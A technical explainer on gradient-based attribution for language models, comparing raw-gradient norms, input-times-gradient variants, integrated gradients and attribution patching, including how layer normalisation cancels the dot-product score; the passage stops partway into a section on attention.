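# When raw gradients do as well as input-times-gradient attribution in language models

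## What the two methods compute

An attribution method scores each part of an input by its importance to one output of a model. For a language model, the parts are usually tokens, the words and word fragments that software splits a text into before the model processes it. If a classifier labels a film review negative, an attribution method might score "dull" high and "the" close to zero. Developers use these scores to check what a model relies on, for instance whether its predictions depend on an accident of the training data.

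Two of the least compute-intensive attribution methods start from the gradient of the output with respect to the input. One uses the gradient directly, and the other, input-times-gradient, multiplies it by the input. Researchers have often presented the multiplication as an improvement, with reasonable arguments, but some tests on text models find that the plain gradient does as well or better. Understanding this disagreement requires careful definitions, because each method has several versions that can rank the same tokens differently.

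### Tokens, embeddings and gradients

A neural network works on numbers, so its first layer replaces each token with a token embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that represents the token. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) used 60 numbers per word in one set of models and 1,000 in another. The network outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, such as the class "positive" or a candidate for the next token. A final formula converts the logits into probabilities.

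The derivative of a logit with respect to one number in an embedding is the rate at which the logit changes as that number changes and everything else stays fixed. If the derivative is 3, raising the number by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. This figure is approximate because the derivative itself changes as the number changes, so the derivative describes how the logit behaves only near the actual input. The derivatives for all the numbers in one token's embedding form a vector called the token's raw gradient. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the raw gradients of all tokens in a single backward pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that this takes one line of code in a common software framework.

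The analyst must also choose which output to differentiate. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used logits, noting that a class's probability can also rise because the scores of the other classes fall. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tried both logits and probabilities on two-class text models. With two classes, the choice does not change how either method ranks the tokens of an input. The probability p is a function of a single logit, so the chain rule multiplies every token's gradient by the same positive factor, p(1 − p). With three or more classes, the ranking can change because each probability also depends on the other classes' logits. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, studied models that predict the next token from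 a vocabulary of thousands. They took the gradient of the difference between the output for the predicted token and the output for one chosen alternative, so their scores concern why the model preferred one token to the other.

### From a vector to a single score

A raw gradient contains as many numbers as the embedding, but a ranking of tokens needs one number each. Aggregation is the rule that turns the vector into a score. For a raw gradient g with components g₁ to g_d, the usual rules are these:

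- **Gradient norm, L2:** the square root of g₁² + … + g_d².
- **Gradient norm, L1:** |g₁| + … + |g_d|. The mean of absolute values is this sum divided by d, and since d is the same for every token it gives the same ranking.
- **Gradient mean:** (g₁ + … + g_d)/d, with the signs left in.

The L2 norm of the gradient is the fastest rate at which the output can change when the embedding moves a short distance in any direction. The gradient mean is proportional to the rate of change when every number in the embedding rises by the same amount, and there is no obvious reason to care about that direction. Positive and negative components also cancel in the mean, so a gradient of (5, −5) has a mean of zero and an L2 norm of 7.07. Researchers have used the name "gradient" for all of these measures. Bastings and colleagues trace the L1 norm and the mean of absolute values to one line of papers, the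 L2 norm to a second and the signed mean to a third.

Input-times-gradient starts with the elementwise product, which multiplies each number in the embedding by the corresponding number in the gradient. There are two common ways to combine these products into a score. The dot-product form adds them, which gives a signed score, and the product-norm form takes the L2 norm of the vector of products, which gives an unsigned score.

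Papers use the name "gradient times input" for both the dot product and the norm of the elementwise product. Bastings and colleagues and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use it for the dot product. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested a method they label "InputXGradient" with two aggregations, the product norm and a mean over the d dimensions. The mean is the dot product divided by d, so it ranks tokens exactly as the dot product does. They measured whether the scores for an English sentence agree with the scores for its translation, and switching from the mean to the norm moved the method from near the bottom of their table to the top. A claim that the gradient beats or loses to input-times-gradient is therefore ambiguous until the reader knows which form the researchers ran.

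Most of the experiments also include a third method, integrated gradients, for comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It averages the gradient at points along a straight line from a reference input to the real input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs. The reference input represents the absence of content and can be a black image, a zero vector or a mask token.

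### A worked example

Suppose an input has three tokens, and each embedding has only two numbers.

| Token | Embedding | Raw gradient | Gradient norm (L2) | Dot product | Product norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | **3** | 0 | 0 |
| B | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | **2** | 1.41 |
| C | (1, −1) | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0 | **2.83** |

The gradient norm ranks A first, the dot product ranks B first and the product norm ranks C first. Token A has the largest gradient, but all of it lies in the second dimension, where A's embedding is zero, so its dot product and product norm are both zero. Token C has non-zero products in both dimensions, 1 × 2 = 2 and −1 × 2 = −2. These cancel in the dot product but not in the product norm, which squares them before adding. Token B has the smallest gradient, but its two products have the same sign, so they add up in the dot product.

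The way each gradient is reduced to a single score also affects the ranking. Under the L1 norm, the gradients of A, B and C score 3, 2 and 4, so C moves ahead of A without any multiplication by the input. The gradient mean also puts C first, with scores of 1.5, 1 and 2.

Real models produce the same kind of conflict. Bastings and colleagues show a sentence from a film-review dataset, scored for a BERT model they had trained to classify sentiment. The L2 gradient norm gives the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, the dot product gives it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling one. A developer who suspects that the classifier associates certain names with a label could not tell from these scores whether the example supports the suspicion. Part of the trouble is that last place in a signed ranking can mean strong evidence against the label rather than no effect.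 Ranking by absolute value will therefore sometimes move a token from the bottom of the list to the top.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The scores diverge partly because they measure different things. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a simple model that predicts total capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10. If the investor holds 100,000 dollars of the first and 1,000 of the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final 115,000 and the second for 10,000 (the paper misprints this last figure as 1,000). The derivative ranks the second investment higher, which is correct for deciding where to put the next dollar, while the derivative times the input ranks the first higher, which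 is correct for explaining how much each investment contributes to the total.

Bastings and Filippova apply the distinction to text, following later work by Ancona's group. They say the gradient measures sensitivity, or how much the output would change if the input changed, while input-times-gradient and integrated gradients measure each input word's marginal effect on the prediction. They call this second quantity "saliency", but Zaman and Belinkov, like many others, use that word for the absolute gradient, so "contribution" is less ambiguous. A model can be highly sensitive at a position where the token contributed little. For example, a small step in token A's second dimension would change the output quickly, but its actual embedding contributes nothing by this measure.

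Only the dot-product form can be read as a token's contribution to the output. It estimates how far the output would fall if the token's embedding were set to zero, the implied reference input, and the estimate is exact for a linear model. The product norm discards the signs needed for this estimate. It is better thought of as the overall size of the per-dimension products, whether they reinforce or cancel each other, so the 2.83 for token C does not correspond to any predicted change in the output.

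Ancona and colleagues say that people usually want an explanation to show contribution, and that sensitivity suits other tasks, such as finding the smallest change to an input that would make a model err. From the definitions alone, we would expect the dot product to identify the tokens a model used better than the gradient norm does.

### Where the methods came from

Simonyan and colleagues introduced the image version of the raw gradient, and they credit Baehrens and others with a similar earlier technique. They reasoned from a linear classifier, in which the size of each pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and that function's weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. The pixels with the largest derivatives are the ones that need to change least to affect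 the class score most. For each pixel, they kept the largest absolute derivative among its three colour values.

For text, the dot product came first. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, tried to find the sentences in a film review that best reveal its verdict. Their network looks up each word's embedding using an indicator vector, which has a 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. To get a derivative with respect to the word itself, they carried backpropagation one step past the embedding to that 1. By the chain rule, this derivative is the dot product of the embedding with its raw gradient. The formula that later papers treat as an improvement on the gradient was therefore first used for text as a gradient with respect to a different variable. It is the rate at which the output changes as the whole embedding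 scales up or down. Denil and colleagues justified it with the sensitivity argument from image models. They differentiated the training loss under an inverted label and took absolute values, so their scores lack the sign that the dot product normally carries.

Li and colleagues used the raw gradient with respect to the embedding. They plotted the absolute derivative for each dimension of each word, and in one experiment averaged these into a single value per word. They also reported a case where the method failed. For a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, the scores for "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" were high only in the second clause. Yet the network correctly classified the whole sentence as very negative, and classified the second clause alone as positive. The first clause must therefore have decided the outcome, but the gradients did not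 show this. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly non-linear models.

The argument that multiplying by the input improves on the raw gradient comes from Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), who studied images and DNA sequences in *Not Just A Black Box*. They claimed that multiplying substantially improves image maps, and interpreted the product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. For DNA, the input indicates which of four bases occupies each position, so multiplying selects the derivative for the base that is present, much as in Denil and colleagues' derivation. Their main proposal was a different method, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. In their DNA experiment, input-times-gradient missed one of the two patterns that defined the positive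 class.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and random scores

Judging one method better than another requires a standard of success, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain why none is obvious in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. A model makes one prediction from many inputs, and infinitely many sets of scores could account for it. "Importance" has no agreed mathematical definition that would single out one set.

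Researchers test attribution scores for faithfulness, which is how well they reflect what the model actually used, and plausibility, which is how well they match what people expect to matter. The two differ when a model reaches its answers in an unexpected way. Bastings and colleagues cite sentiment classifiers that largely ignored the text of a film review if it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". Faithful scores for such a classifier would highlight the digits, but a reader might prefer a method that highlighted "wonderful". Judging a method by eye therefore tends to reward plausibility. Bastings and Filippova argue that faithfulness is what matters to developers, who need to understand and perhaps repair a model whose reasoning may not resemble a person's.

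Any such test also needs a chance baseline. Random scores provide one, and both Bastings and colleagues and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh include them as a control. The baseline depends on the length of the text. Inputs in the sentence dataset that Bastings and colleagues used average 20 tokens, so random scores rank a single important token first about one time in twenty. Their full-length film reviews are about ten times longer, so the rate drops to roughly one in two hundred.

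## What multiplying by the input adds in theory

Interpreting the dot product of the gradient and the embedding as a token's contribution relies on a large hypothetical change, setting the embedding to zero. The argument for multiplying by the input therefore depends on whether that change is meaningful and whether the dot product estimates its effect accurately.

### Setting an embedding to zero

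Let f be the chosen output, e one token's embedding and g the raw gradient of f with respect to e, with the other tokens held fixed. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates f near e with a linear function that has the same value and slope at e. Under that approximation, moving the embedding from e to a reference vector r changes the output by g · (r − e). If r is the zero vector, the output should fall by about e · g, which is the dot-product form of input-times-gradient. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) also presents the method as the case where the reference is zero.

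For a linear model, the approximation is exact. If f = b + w₁·e₁ + … + wₙ·eₙ, the gradient for token i is wᵢ everywhere, and zeroing that token removes wᵢ·eᵢ from the output. The tokens' scores then add up to the difference between the output on the real input and on an all-zero input, a property called completeness.

Integrated gradients is complete for non-linear models too, because the slopes along a path add up to the total change between its ends. Software can only sample the path, typically at 20 to 300 points according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). If it samples only the real input and uses zero as the reference, the average gradient is g, the difference between the inputs is e, and the token's total is e · g. Input-times-gradient is therefore integrated gradients with a single step. It also comes from a Taylor expansion around the real input,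 where the gradient is computed, evaluated at zero, and not from one "around the origin" as Sarpong and Commey describe it.

An input's score can depend on what the attribution method measures. For the function f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives each input a score of 1/2, and these scores add up to the output of 1. Input-times-gradient gives each input a score of 1, which is how much the output would fall if that input alone were set to zero. These scores add up to 2 because each input gets full credit for an effect that needs both.

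In a deep network the estimate can also be wrong for a single token, because the slope at the real input may differ greatly from the slope between that input and zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, looked for this in an LSTM language model, a type of recurrent network. They took 20 passages, multiplied the embeddings of the first ten words by a common factor α, and recorded the probability of the next word as α rose from 0 to 1. In 19 of the passages, the probability started near zero, fluctuated at intermediate values of α and had flattened out by α = 1, which they call saturation.

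By the chain rule, the slope of that curve at α = 1 equals the sum of the ten words' dot-product scores. When the curve is flat there, these scores add up to almost zero, even though the ten words together produced the whole prediction. In one of the paper's examples, the model gave "than" a probability of 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more". Integrated gradients assigned 0.66 to "more", but the signed gradient score for "more" was −0.0009. Multiplying by the embedding doesn't solve this problem, because the dot product uses the same gradient at the same flat point.

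Saturation can change a ranking only if it shrinks some tokens' gradients more than others, as it did in the paper's other text example. The model had to predict the second "ual" in a sentence. Integrated gradients scored the earlier "ual" about twice as high as any other word, while the plain gradient ranked "after" above it. Two chosen examples can't establish how often this happens, but they show that saturation can distort the ranking as well as the scale.

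### The largest effect of a small change

Now suppose the embedding moves by a small vector δ of length at most ε. To first order, the output changes by g · δ, which is largest when δ has length ε and points in the same direction as g. This largest change is ε times the L2 norm of g, so ranking tokens by the L2 gradient norm ranks them by how much a small move of the embedding, with the same length limit for every token, could change the output.

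The L1 norm similarly measures the largest change in the output when each component of the embedding can move independently by up to ε. Moving every component by ε in the direction of its derivative's sign produces this change, which equals ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|). Choosing between the two norms means choosing which small changes to treat as equal in size.

For a smooth function, the error in these estimates shrinks with the square of ε, so the gradient norm is accurate when ε is small enough. But a small change to an embedding usually doesn't correspond to any possible edit to the text, because there is generally no token whose embedding is e + δ. The dot product estimates the effect of a larger change, which is closer to what people mean by removing a word, and its error depends on how much the function curves over the full length of the embedding.

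*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) calls the gradient a "local" attribution and its product with the input a "global" one, and argues that the two should be compared separately because they capture different things. On this view, a ranking of gradient norms against dot products depends partly on whether the test measures local or global attribution.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that users usually care about the effect of removing a feature, and that a gradient is a good proxy for this effect only if the model is roughly linear between the input with the feature and the input without it. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this linearity, and users may have no way to check for it. The objection applies to the dot product as much as to the gradient norm, because multiplying the gradient by the embedding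 estimates a more useful quantity but doesn't make the model more linear.

### Length and angle

The dot product can also be written as

e · g = ‖e‖ × ‖g‖ × cos θ,

where ‖e‖ and ‖g‖ are the L2 lengths of the embedding and the gradient, and θ is the angle between them. Multiplying by the input therefore rescales each token's gradient norm by the factor ‖e‖ cos θ. The two rankings must agree if this factor is positive and equal for all tokens, or if it is positive and never falls as the gradient gets longer. Otherwise a token with a short gradient can overtake one with a long gradient. In the worked example, token A's embedding and gradient are at right angles, so the cosine is zero and the long gradient counts for nothing.

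Unrelated vectors with many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, the size of the embeddings in the standard small version of BERT, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√768, or 0.036, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. If embeddings and gradients were unrelated, the cosine would add only noise. For example, if two tokens had equally long embeddings and independent random angles, but one had a gradient twice as long as the other's, the signed dot product would rank the token with the shorter gradient first half the time. Ranking by absolute value would do so about 30% of the time.

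So the dot product can beat the gradient norm only if the angles in a trained model carry information about what the model used. There is some reason to expect that they do, since training moves each embedding along gradients of the loss. But those gradients come from the loss on many sentences, whereas an attribution uses the gradient of one output on one sentence. How much the angles help has to be measured, and it could differ between models.

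### Why the product norm may behave like the gradient norm

The product norm contains no cosine, and under a simple assumption it reduces to approximately the gradient norm. This argument is a derivation, not a measurement on a real model.

The square of the product norm is e₁²g₁² + … + e_d²g_d². Suppose that, across the d dimensions of one token, the squared embedding entries are uncorrelated with the squared gradient entries. The average of the products then equals the product of the averages, which is (‖e‖²/d) × (‖g‖²/d). Multiplying by d to turn the average back into a sum, and taking the square root, gives

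product norm ≈ ‖e‖ × ‖g‖ / √d.

The √d is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If the embeddings also have similar lengths, the product norm ranks tokens almost exactly as the gradient norm does. A researcher who finds little difference between the two methods may therefore have computed nearly the same quantity with both.

In the worked example, the formula is exact for tokens B and C, whose two embedding entries are equal in size. For token A, whose embedding and gradient do not overlap, it predicts 4.24, but the true value is 0. Real embeddings are less extreme, but a few unusually large dimensions would cause a milder form of the same error. Suppose one dimension out of 768 holds half of every embedding's squared length. A token with 1% of its squared gradient in that dimension would score about twice what the formula predicts, and a token with none there would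 score about 0.7 times the prediction. Two tokens with equal gradient norms could then differ threefold in product norm, largely because of that one dimension.

Differences in embedding length also make the two methods' results differ, because the norm of the product gives higher scores to tokens with long embeddings. Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard size, so taking the input after that step can remove much of this variation.

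### Where the input begins

The distinction between a raw gradient and a multiplied one depends on which numbers we treat as the input. Denil and colleagues started one step before the embedding, at the word's indicator vector, also called a one-hot code. If v is that code, the embedding is a weighted sum of the rows of the embedding table:

e = v₁E₁ + v₂E₂ + … ,

where Eⱼ is the embedding of vocabulary item j. Raising vⱼ slightly moves e in the direction of Eⱼ, so by the chain rule the derivative of the output with respect to vⱼ is Eⱼ · g. For the token that is actually present, Eⱼ is e, and the derivative is e · g.

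For the same network, the dot product is a single component of the raw gradient if we treat the code as the input, but we have to multiply the gradient by the input to get it if we start from the embedding. The code is sometimes the model's actual input. In *Small Language Models for Tabular Data*, Badger (2022) fed one-hot characters straight into a small transformer, with no separate embedding step, so the natural raw gradient for that model has one component per possible character.

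The gradient norm also depends on whether the gradient is taken with respect to the one-hot code or the embedding. The norm over the whole one-hot code combines Eⱼ · g for every item in the vocabulary, so it can rank tokens differently from the length of g, the gradient with respect to the embedding. An instruction to use the raw gradient is therefore incomplete unless it names the layer.

The inactive components are useful for estimating the effect of replacing a token. The first-order estimate for replacing the current token with vocabulary item j is Eⱼ · g − e · g. A single backward pass supplies the g needed to estimate every substitution at every position. Each estimate compares the token with another real token, rather than with the vector of zeros used by the ordinary dot product.

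### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* how much attributions depend on where zero lies on the input scale. They trained a network to classify handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so the values ran from −1 to 0.

The second network needed no retraining. A first-layer unit computes w · x + b, so if every input x becomes x + m, replacing b with b − w · m cancels the shift:

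w · (x + m) + b − w · m = w · x + b.

All the later layers receive the same numbers as before. The two networks make identical predictions, with 98.3% accuracy, and have identical gradients at corresponding inputs, but input-times-gradient produced different maps for them. It gives a score of 0 to any pixel whose value is 0, so for a digit drawn in pure white on black, only the strokes can receive a nonzero score in the first encoding, where the background is 0, and only the background can in the second, where the strokes are 0.

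Kindermans and colleagues then showed that they could produce almost any map by choosing the shift. They solved for the m that would make the product of input and gradient match a hand-drawn cat, and limited the size of m so that the digit stayed visible. The resulting explanation of the digit classification visibly contained a cat. They note that a person would spot a cat in an image, but that it is unclear how anyone would notice a similar distortion in a language model.

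It seems right that the two maps differ, because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other, and comparing an image with a black one should give a different result from comparing it with a white one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the gradient is the better explanation. It does show that multiplying by the input adds a comparison that the model's predictions don't determine, so that comparison needs a separate justification.

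The same kind of shift is possible in text models. A BERT classifier adds a position vector to each token embedding before any further processing. If we add a constant vector c to every token embedding and subtract c from every position vector, the sums and predictions stay the same. The raw gradients are also unchanged, but each token's dot-product score changes by c · g, which differs between tokens and can change their ranking. Training usually starts with embeddings scattered around zero, so the origin is not wholly arbitrary, but moving it would not change the predictions.

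The gradient norm also has a weakness, which is that it depends on how the embedding dimensions are scaled. If we multiply one dimension by ten and divide the weights applied to it by ten, the predictions stay the same, but the derivative for that dimension becomes ten times smaller. The dot product doesn't change because the two factors cancel. The table, which follows from the definitions, shows the effect of three such changes, each with a compensating change in the next layer.

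| Change to all embeddings | Gradient norm (L2) | Dot product | Product norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant vector | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Rescale individual dimensions | Changes | Same | Same |
| Rotate the embedding space | Same | Same | Changes |

All three scores depend on more than the model's predictions. The dot product needs a meaningful zero, and the gradient norm needs a meaningful scale for each dimension. The product norm needs both a meaningful zero and meaningful axes, so it is the hardest of the three to justify theoretically.

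### Whether a zero embedding means "no token"

Kindermans and colleagues report that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a zero vector as the reference for text and a black image for vision. The scaling experiment by Sundararajan and colleagues gives some support for using a zero vector. When all ten embeddings were set to zero, the language model gave the actual next word almost no probability, except in the one passage where that word was the out-of-vocabulary symbol. A model with no information might well behave like this, but a model fed nonsense could also give the right word a low probability. Zeroing all ten words also differs from zeroing one and leaving the other nine intact.

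The main argument against using zero as the baseline is that an ordinary language model never encounters a zero embedding during training. Madsen and colleagues point out that the output on such an input reflects how the model extrapolates, which may have little to do with the role of the missing token. They work at Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B to avoid this problem. Steerling-8B is trained to recover tokens that have been randomly replaced with a mask token, so it learns to treat the mask as "no information at this position". They define an input token's importance as the drop in the output's logit when the mask replaces that token.

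Training can also teach a model to treat the zero vector as absence. In Badger's experiments with tabular data, marking missing characters with an all-zero code worked about as well as using a special placeholder character. A zero input is a sensible stand-in for absence in a model trained this way, but most language models are not.

For other models, the Taylor formula allows any reference r, and (e − r) · g takes almost no more computation than e · g. If the model was trained with a mask token, r can be that token's embedding. Sarpong and Commey also list the average input as a common reference. Adding a constant vector to every embedding shifts their average by the same vector, so using the average as r would remove the problem that Kindermans and colleagues identified. However, the average may not resemble any input the model was trained on, and changing the reference generally changes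 the ranking. For the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1), moving the integrated-gradients reference from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the scores from 1/2 each to 0 and 1.

### Attribution patching

Researchers who study the internals of language models often use the same formula with a reference taken from a real input. They start from activation patching, in which they run a model on two similar prompts, copy one activation (the number or vector that some part of the network produces) from the second run into the first, and measure the effect on the output. Each component tested this way needs its own forward pass, so Nanda's *Attribution Patching* proposed estimating the effects with gradients.

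Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write the estimate as

(activation on the altered prompt − activation on the original prompt) · gradient on the original prompt.

Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the gradients, however many components there are. The expression is the first-order estimate g · (r − e) with a real activation as r, so it predicts the result of an intervention that a researcher could carry out. A constant shift does not change it, because the constant cancels in the difference. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference form, with the sign reversed, "input-times-gradient", a name that already has several meanings.

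Attribution patching can also be applied to token embeddings. If the original prompt mentions Paris and the altered one mentions Rome, the score at that position estimates how much changing the city would change the output. Any position where both prompts have the same token gets a score of zero at the embedding layer, however much the model relies on that token. Attribution patching therefore explains the difference between two prompts, and the user must choose a second prompt that differs in a relevant way.

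Assuming linearity causes error even with a real reference. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the formula assumes the two activations are close, and uses a variant based on integrated gradients for better accuracy. Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with true activation patching on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The fit was weak, with an R² of 0.27, and the estimates were on average about twice the real effects. When they gradually moved one overestimated activation from its original to its altered value, the effect on the output levelled off, so the initial slope overestimated the full effect.

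The ranking was still useful despite the poor estimates of size. Syed and colleagues used the scores to recover the connections that earlier researchers had identified as important for three tasks, and found that attribution patching did best on two of them, ahead of a slower method based on activation patching. They caution that the earlier findings are imperfect. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, also found attribution patching the best of the fast approximations they tested, but identified two kinds of failure that make it miss important components. They corrected for both and provided a way to bound the probability that important components remain undetected. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes computing the fast scores for all components and adding a second-order term, which accounts for curvature, only where the scores look unreliable.

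## How layer normalisation affects input-times-gradient

The dot product of an embedding and its gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the whole embedding grows or shrinks. Most current language models are transformers, which repeatedly apply layer normalisation to rescale each token's vector to a standard size. If a vector's size has no effect on the output, its dot product with its gradient is zero, however much the model relies on the token.

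### Why the dot product cancels

Layer normalisation takes a vector x with d components, subtracts their mean μ from each one and divides the results by their standard deviation:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(Var[x] + ε).

Var[x] is the variance of the components, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The model then multiplies each yᵢ by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) describes RMSNorm, the variant used in Llama models, which does not subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square of the components.

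Multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by that number. The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22), apart from a tiny difference due to ε.

Suppose the rest of the model receives x only through the normalisation, and let f(x) be the output. If we ignore ε, f(tx) = f(x) for every positive t, so the derivative of f(tx) with respect to t is zero. By the chain rule, that derivative at t = 1 is x · g, where g is the gradient of f at x. The dot-product form of input-times-gradient is therefore zero, which means the gradient is perpendicular to the input. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) derives the same result for network weights followed by a normalisation step, since rescaling those weights also leaves the output unchanged.

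A function of two numbers shows the effect. Let f = x₁/‖x‖, the first component of x after rescaling x to length 1. At x = (3, 4) the length is 5 and f is 0.6. The derivatives are

∂f/∂x₁ = x₂²/‖x‖³ = 16/125 = 0.128,

∂f/∂x₂ = −x₁x₂/‖x‖³ = −12/125 = −0.096.

| Score at x = (3, 4) | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | √(0.128² + 0.096²) | 0.16 |
| Dot product | 3 × 0.128 − 4 × 0.096 | 0 |
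| Product norm | √(0.384² + 0.384²) | 0.54 |

The function is undefined at x = (0, 0), but adding a small ε under the square root makes it 0 there. Removing the vector then lowers the output by 0.6, while the dot product predicts no change. This is an extreme case of saturation, because the output stays at 0.6 as x shrinks towards zero, and it starts to fall only when x is so short that ε matters.

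### What remains after the cancellation

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out how much of the score gets through when ε is not zero. Write R(xᵢ) for the product of xᵢ and its derivative, and R(yᵢ) for the same product on the other side of the normalisation. Their Proposition 3.2 states that

Σ R(xᵢ) = (1 − Var[x]/(ε + Var[x])) × Σ R(yᵢ).

The factor in brackets equals ε/(ε + Var[x]). With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the total on the input side is about one millionth of the total on the output side. Single-precision arithmetic carries roughly seven significant digits, so rounding error could be much larger than the total that remains. A larger ε would preserve more of the total, but developers choose ε for numerical stability and keep it small.

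Ali and colleagues describe the sums as running over the tokens of the input. The algebra holds for any set of numbers normalised together, and in standard language models that set is the d components of a single token's vector. This matters for ranking because each token's dot product then collapses separately, not just the total over the whole text.

The raw gradient mostly survives. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) gives the formula for passing a gradient back through the step, before the learned scale and shift:

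gradient at x = (1/σ) × (I − yyᵀ/d − 11ᵀ/d) × gradient at y,

where σ is the standard deviation of x, I is the identity matrix and **1** is the vector of all ones. The formula removes two directions from the gradient, the one along y and the one along **1**, and divides the rest by σ. A vector with 768 components has 766 other directions left. But x is itself a combination of the two missing directions, σy + μ**1**, so the dot product looks for the gradient exactly where the normalisation has removed it.

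The same formula shows that the gradient's dot product with **1**, which is the sum of its components, is also zero just before a layer normalisation. Averaging the signed components there would therefore rank tokens by rounding error. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so it doesn't force the gradient mean to zero.

Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) found that layer normalisation barely changes the direction of a gradient. They used gradients to find directions inside language models that correspond to particular tasks, once differentiating through layer normalisation and once ignoring it. The lowest cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.998. They also proved that, for a randomly chosen direction, the expected angle between the two versions is below a bound of about 4 degrees in 768 dimensions.

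Layer normalisation does change the length of the gradient, because it divides by σ. *KiteNorm* (2026) proves a related upper bound, that the step can stretch a gradient by at most the learned scale divided by σ. A token with a long vector therefore tends to get a shorter gradient, and the gradient norm will underrate it compared with a gradient taken after the normalisation. The product norm roughly reverses this. It is approximately ‖x‖ × ‖g‖/√d under the assumption used earlier, and if the mean of x is close to zero, ‖x‖ is close to σ√d. The σ in ‖x‖ then cancels the division by σ in the gradient, so the product norm before the step is close to the gradient norm after it. In a model that normalises its embeddings, the product norm may therefore be a sensible score for reasons unrelated to contribution.

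### Where the cancellation is exact

BERT adds three vectors for each token, one for the word, one for its position and one for the segment of text it belongs to, and normalises the sum at once. No other path leads around this step. The score then depends on which vector the analyst treats as the input:

| Vector treated as the input in BERT | Dot product for one token |
|---|---|
| Sum of the three vectors, before normalisation | Zero, apart from the effect of ε |
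| Word embedding alone | Minus the combined score of the position and segment vectors |
| Output of the normalisation | Can take any value |

The second row follows from the first. If (word + position + segment) · g is zero, then word · g must equal −(position + segment) · g. A high positive score for "dull" in a review would mean only that the vectors for its position and segment had an equally large negative score, so it would not measure the word's contribution in the usual sense. The raw gradient is the same vector in the first two rows, because any change to the word embedding changes the sum by the same amount. The gradient norm therefore doesn't depend on which of the two rows is used.

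Integrated gradients has the same problem. Scaling all the summed vectors by α leaves BERT's output unchanged but multiplies every gradient by 1/α. The average gradient along the path from zero is then the ordinary gradient times a constant that is the same for every token, and its dot product with the input is again zero. The output actually changes so close to the zero reference that a few dozen sample points can easily miss the change. This may help explain why the two methods get identical scores on BERT in one test with planted shortcuts, although their rankings differed in the "eastwood" example.

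A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which adds its result to a running vector for each token. The path that carries this vector forward is called the residual path. In Llama-type models, each block normalises a copy of the running vector for its own use, while the residual path carries the unnormalised original. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) calls this a pre-normalisation design. BERT instead normalises after adding, so the derivative of the normalisation multiplies the residual path as well as the block's own result, as *KiteNorm* points out.

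In a Llama-type model, the cancellation is only partial. The embedding e is normalised before it reaches the first attention step, so the gradient through that route is perpendicular to e and adds exactly zero to e · g (ignoring ε), even if attention copies the word's meaning to every later position. The entire score comes through the residual path. The next normalisation acts on e plus the attention step's output, so the gradient passing back through it is perpendicular to that sum rather than to e, and later steps therefore contribute to the score.

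### Attention breaks the sum as well

Attention moves information between tokens. For each position j, it computes a weighted average of the token vectors, yⱼ = Σ pᵢⱼxᵢ, where the weights pᵢⱼ are positive, add up to 1 and depend on how well the vectors match. Each xᵢ therefore affects yⱼ both as one of the vectors in the average and through the weights.

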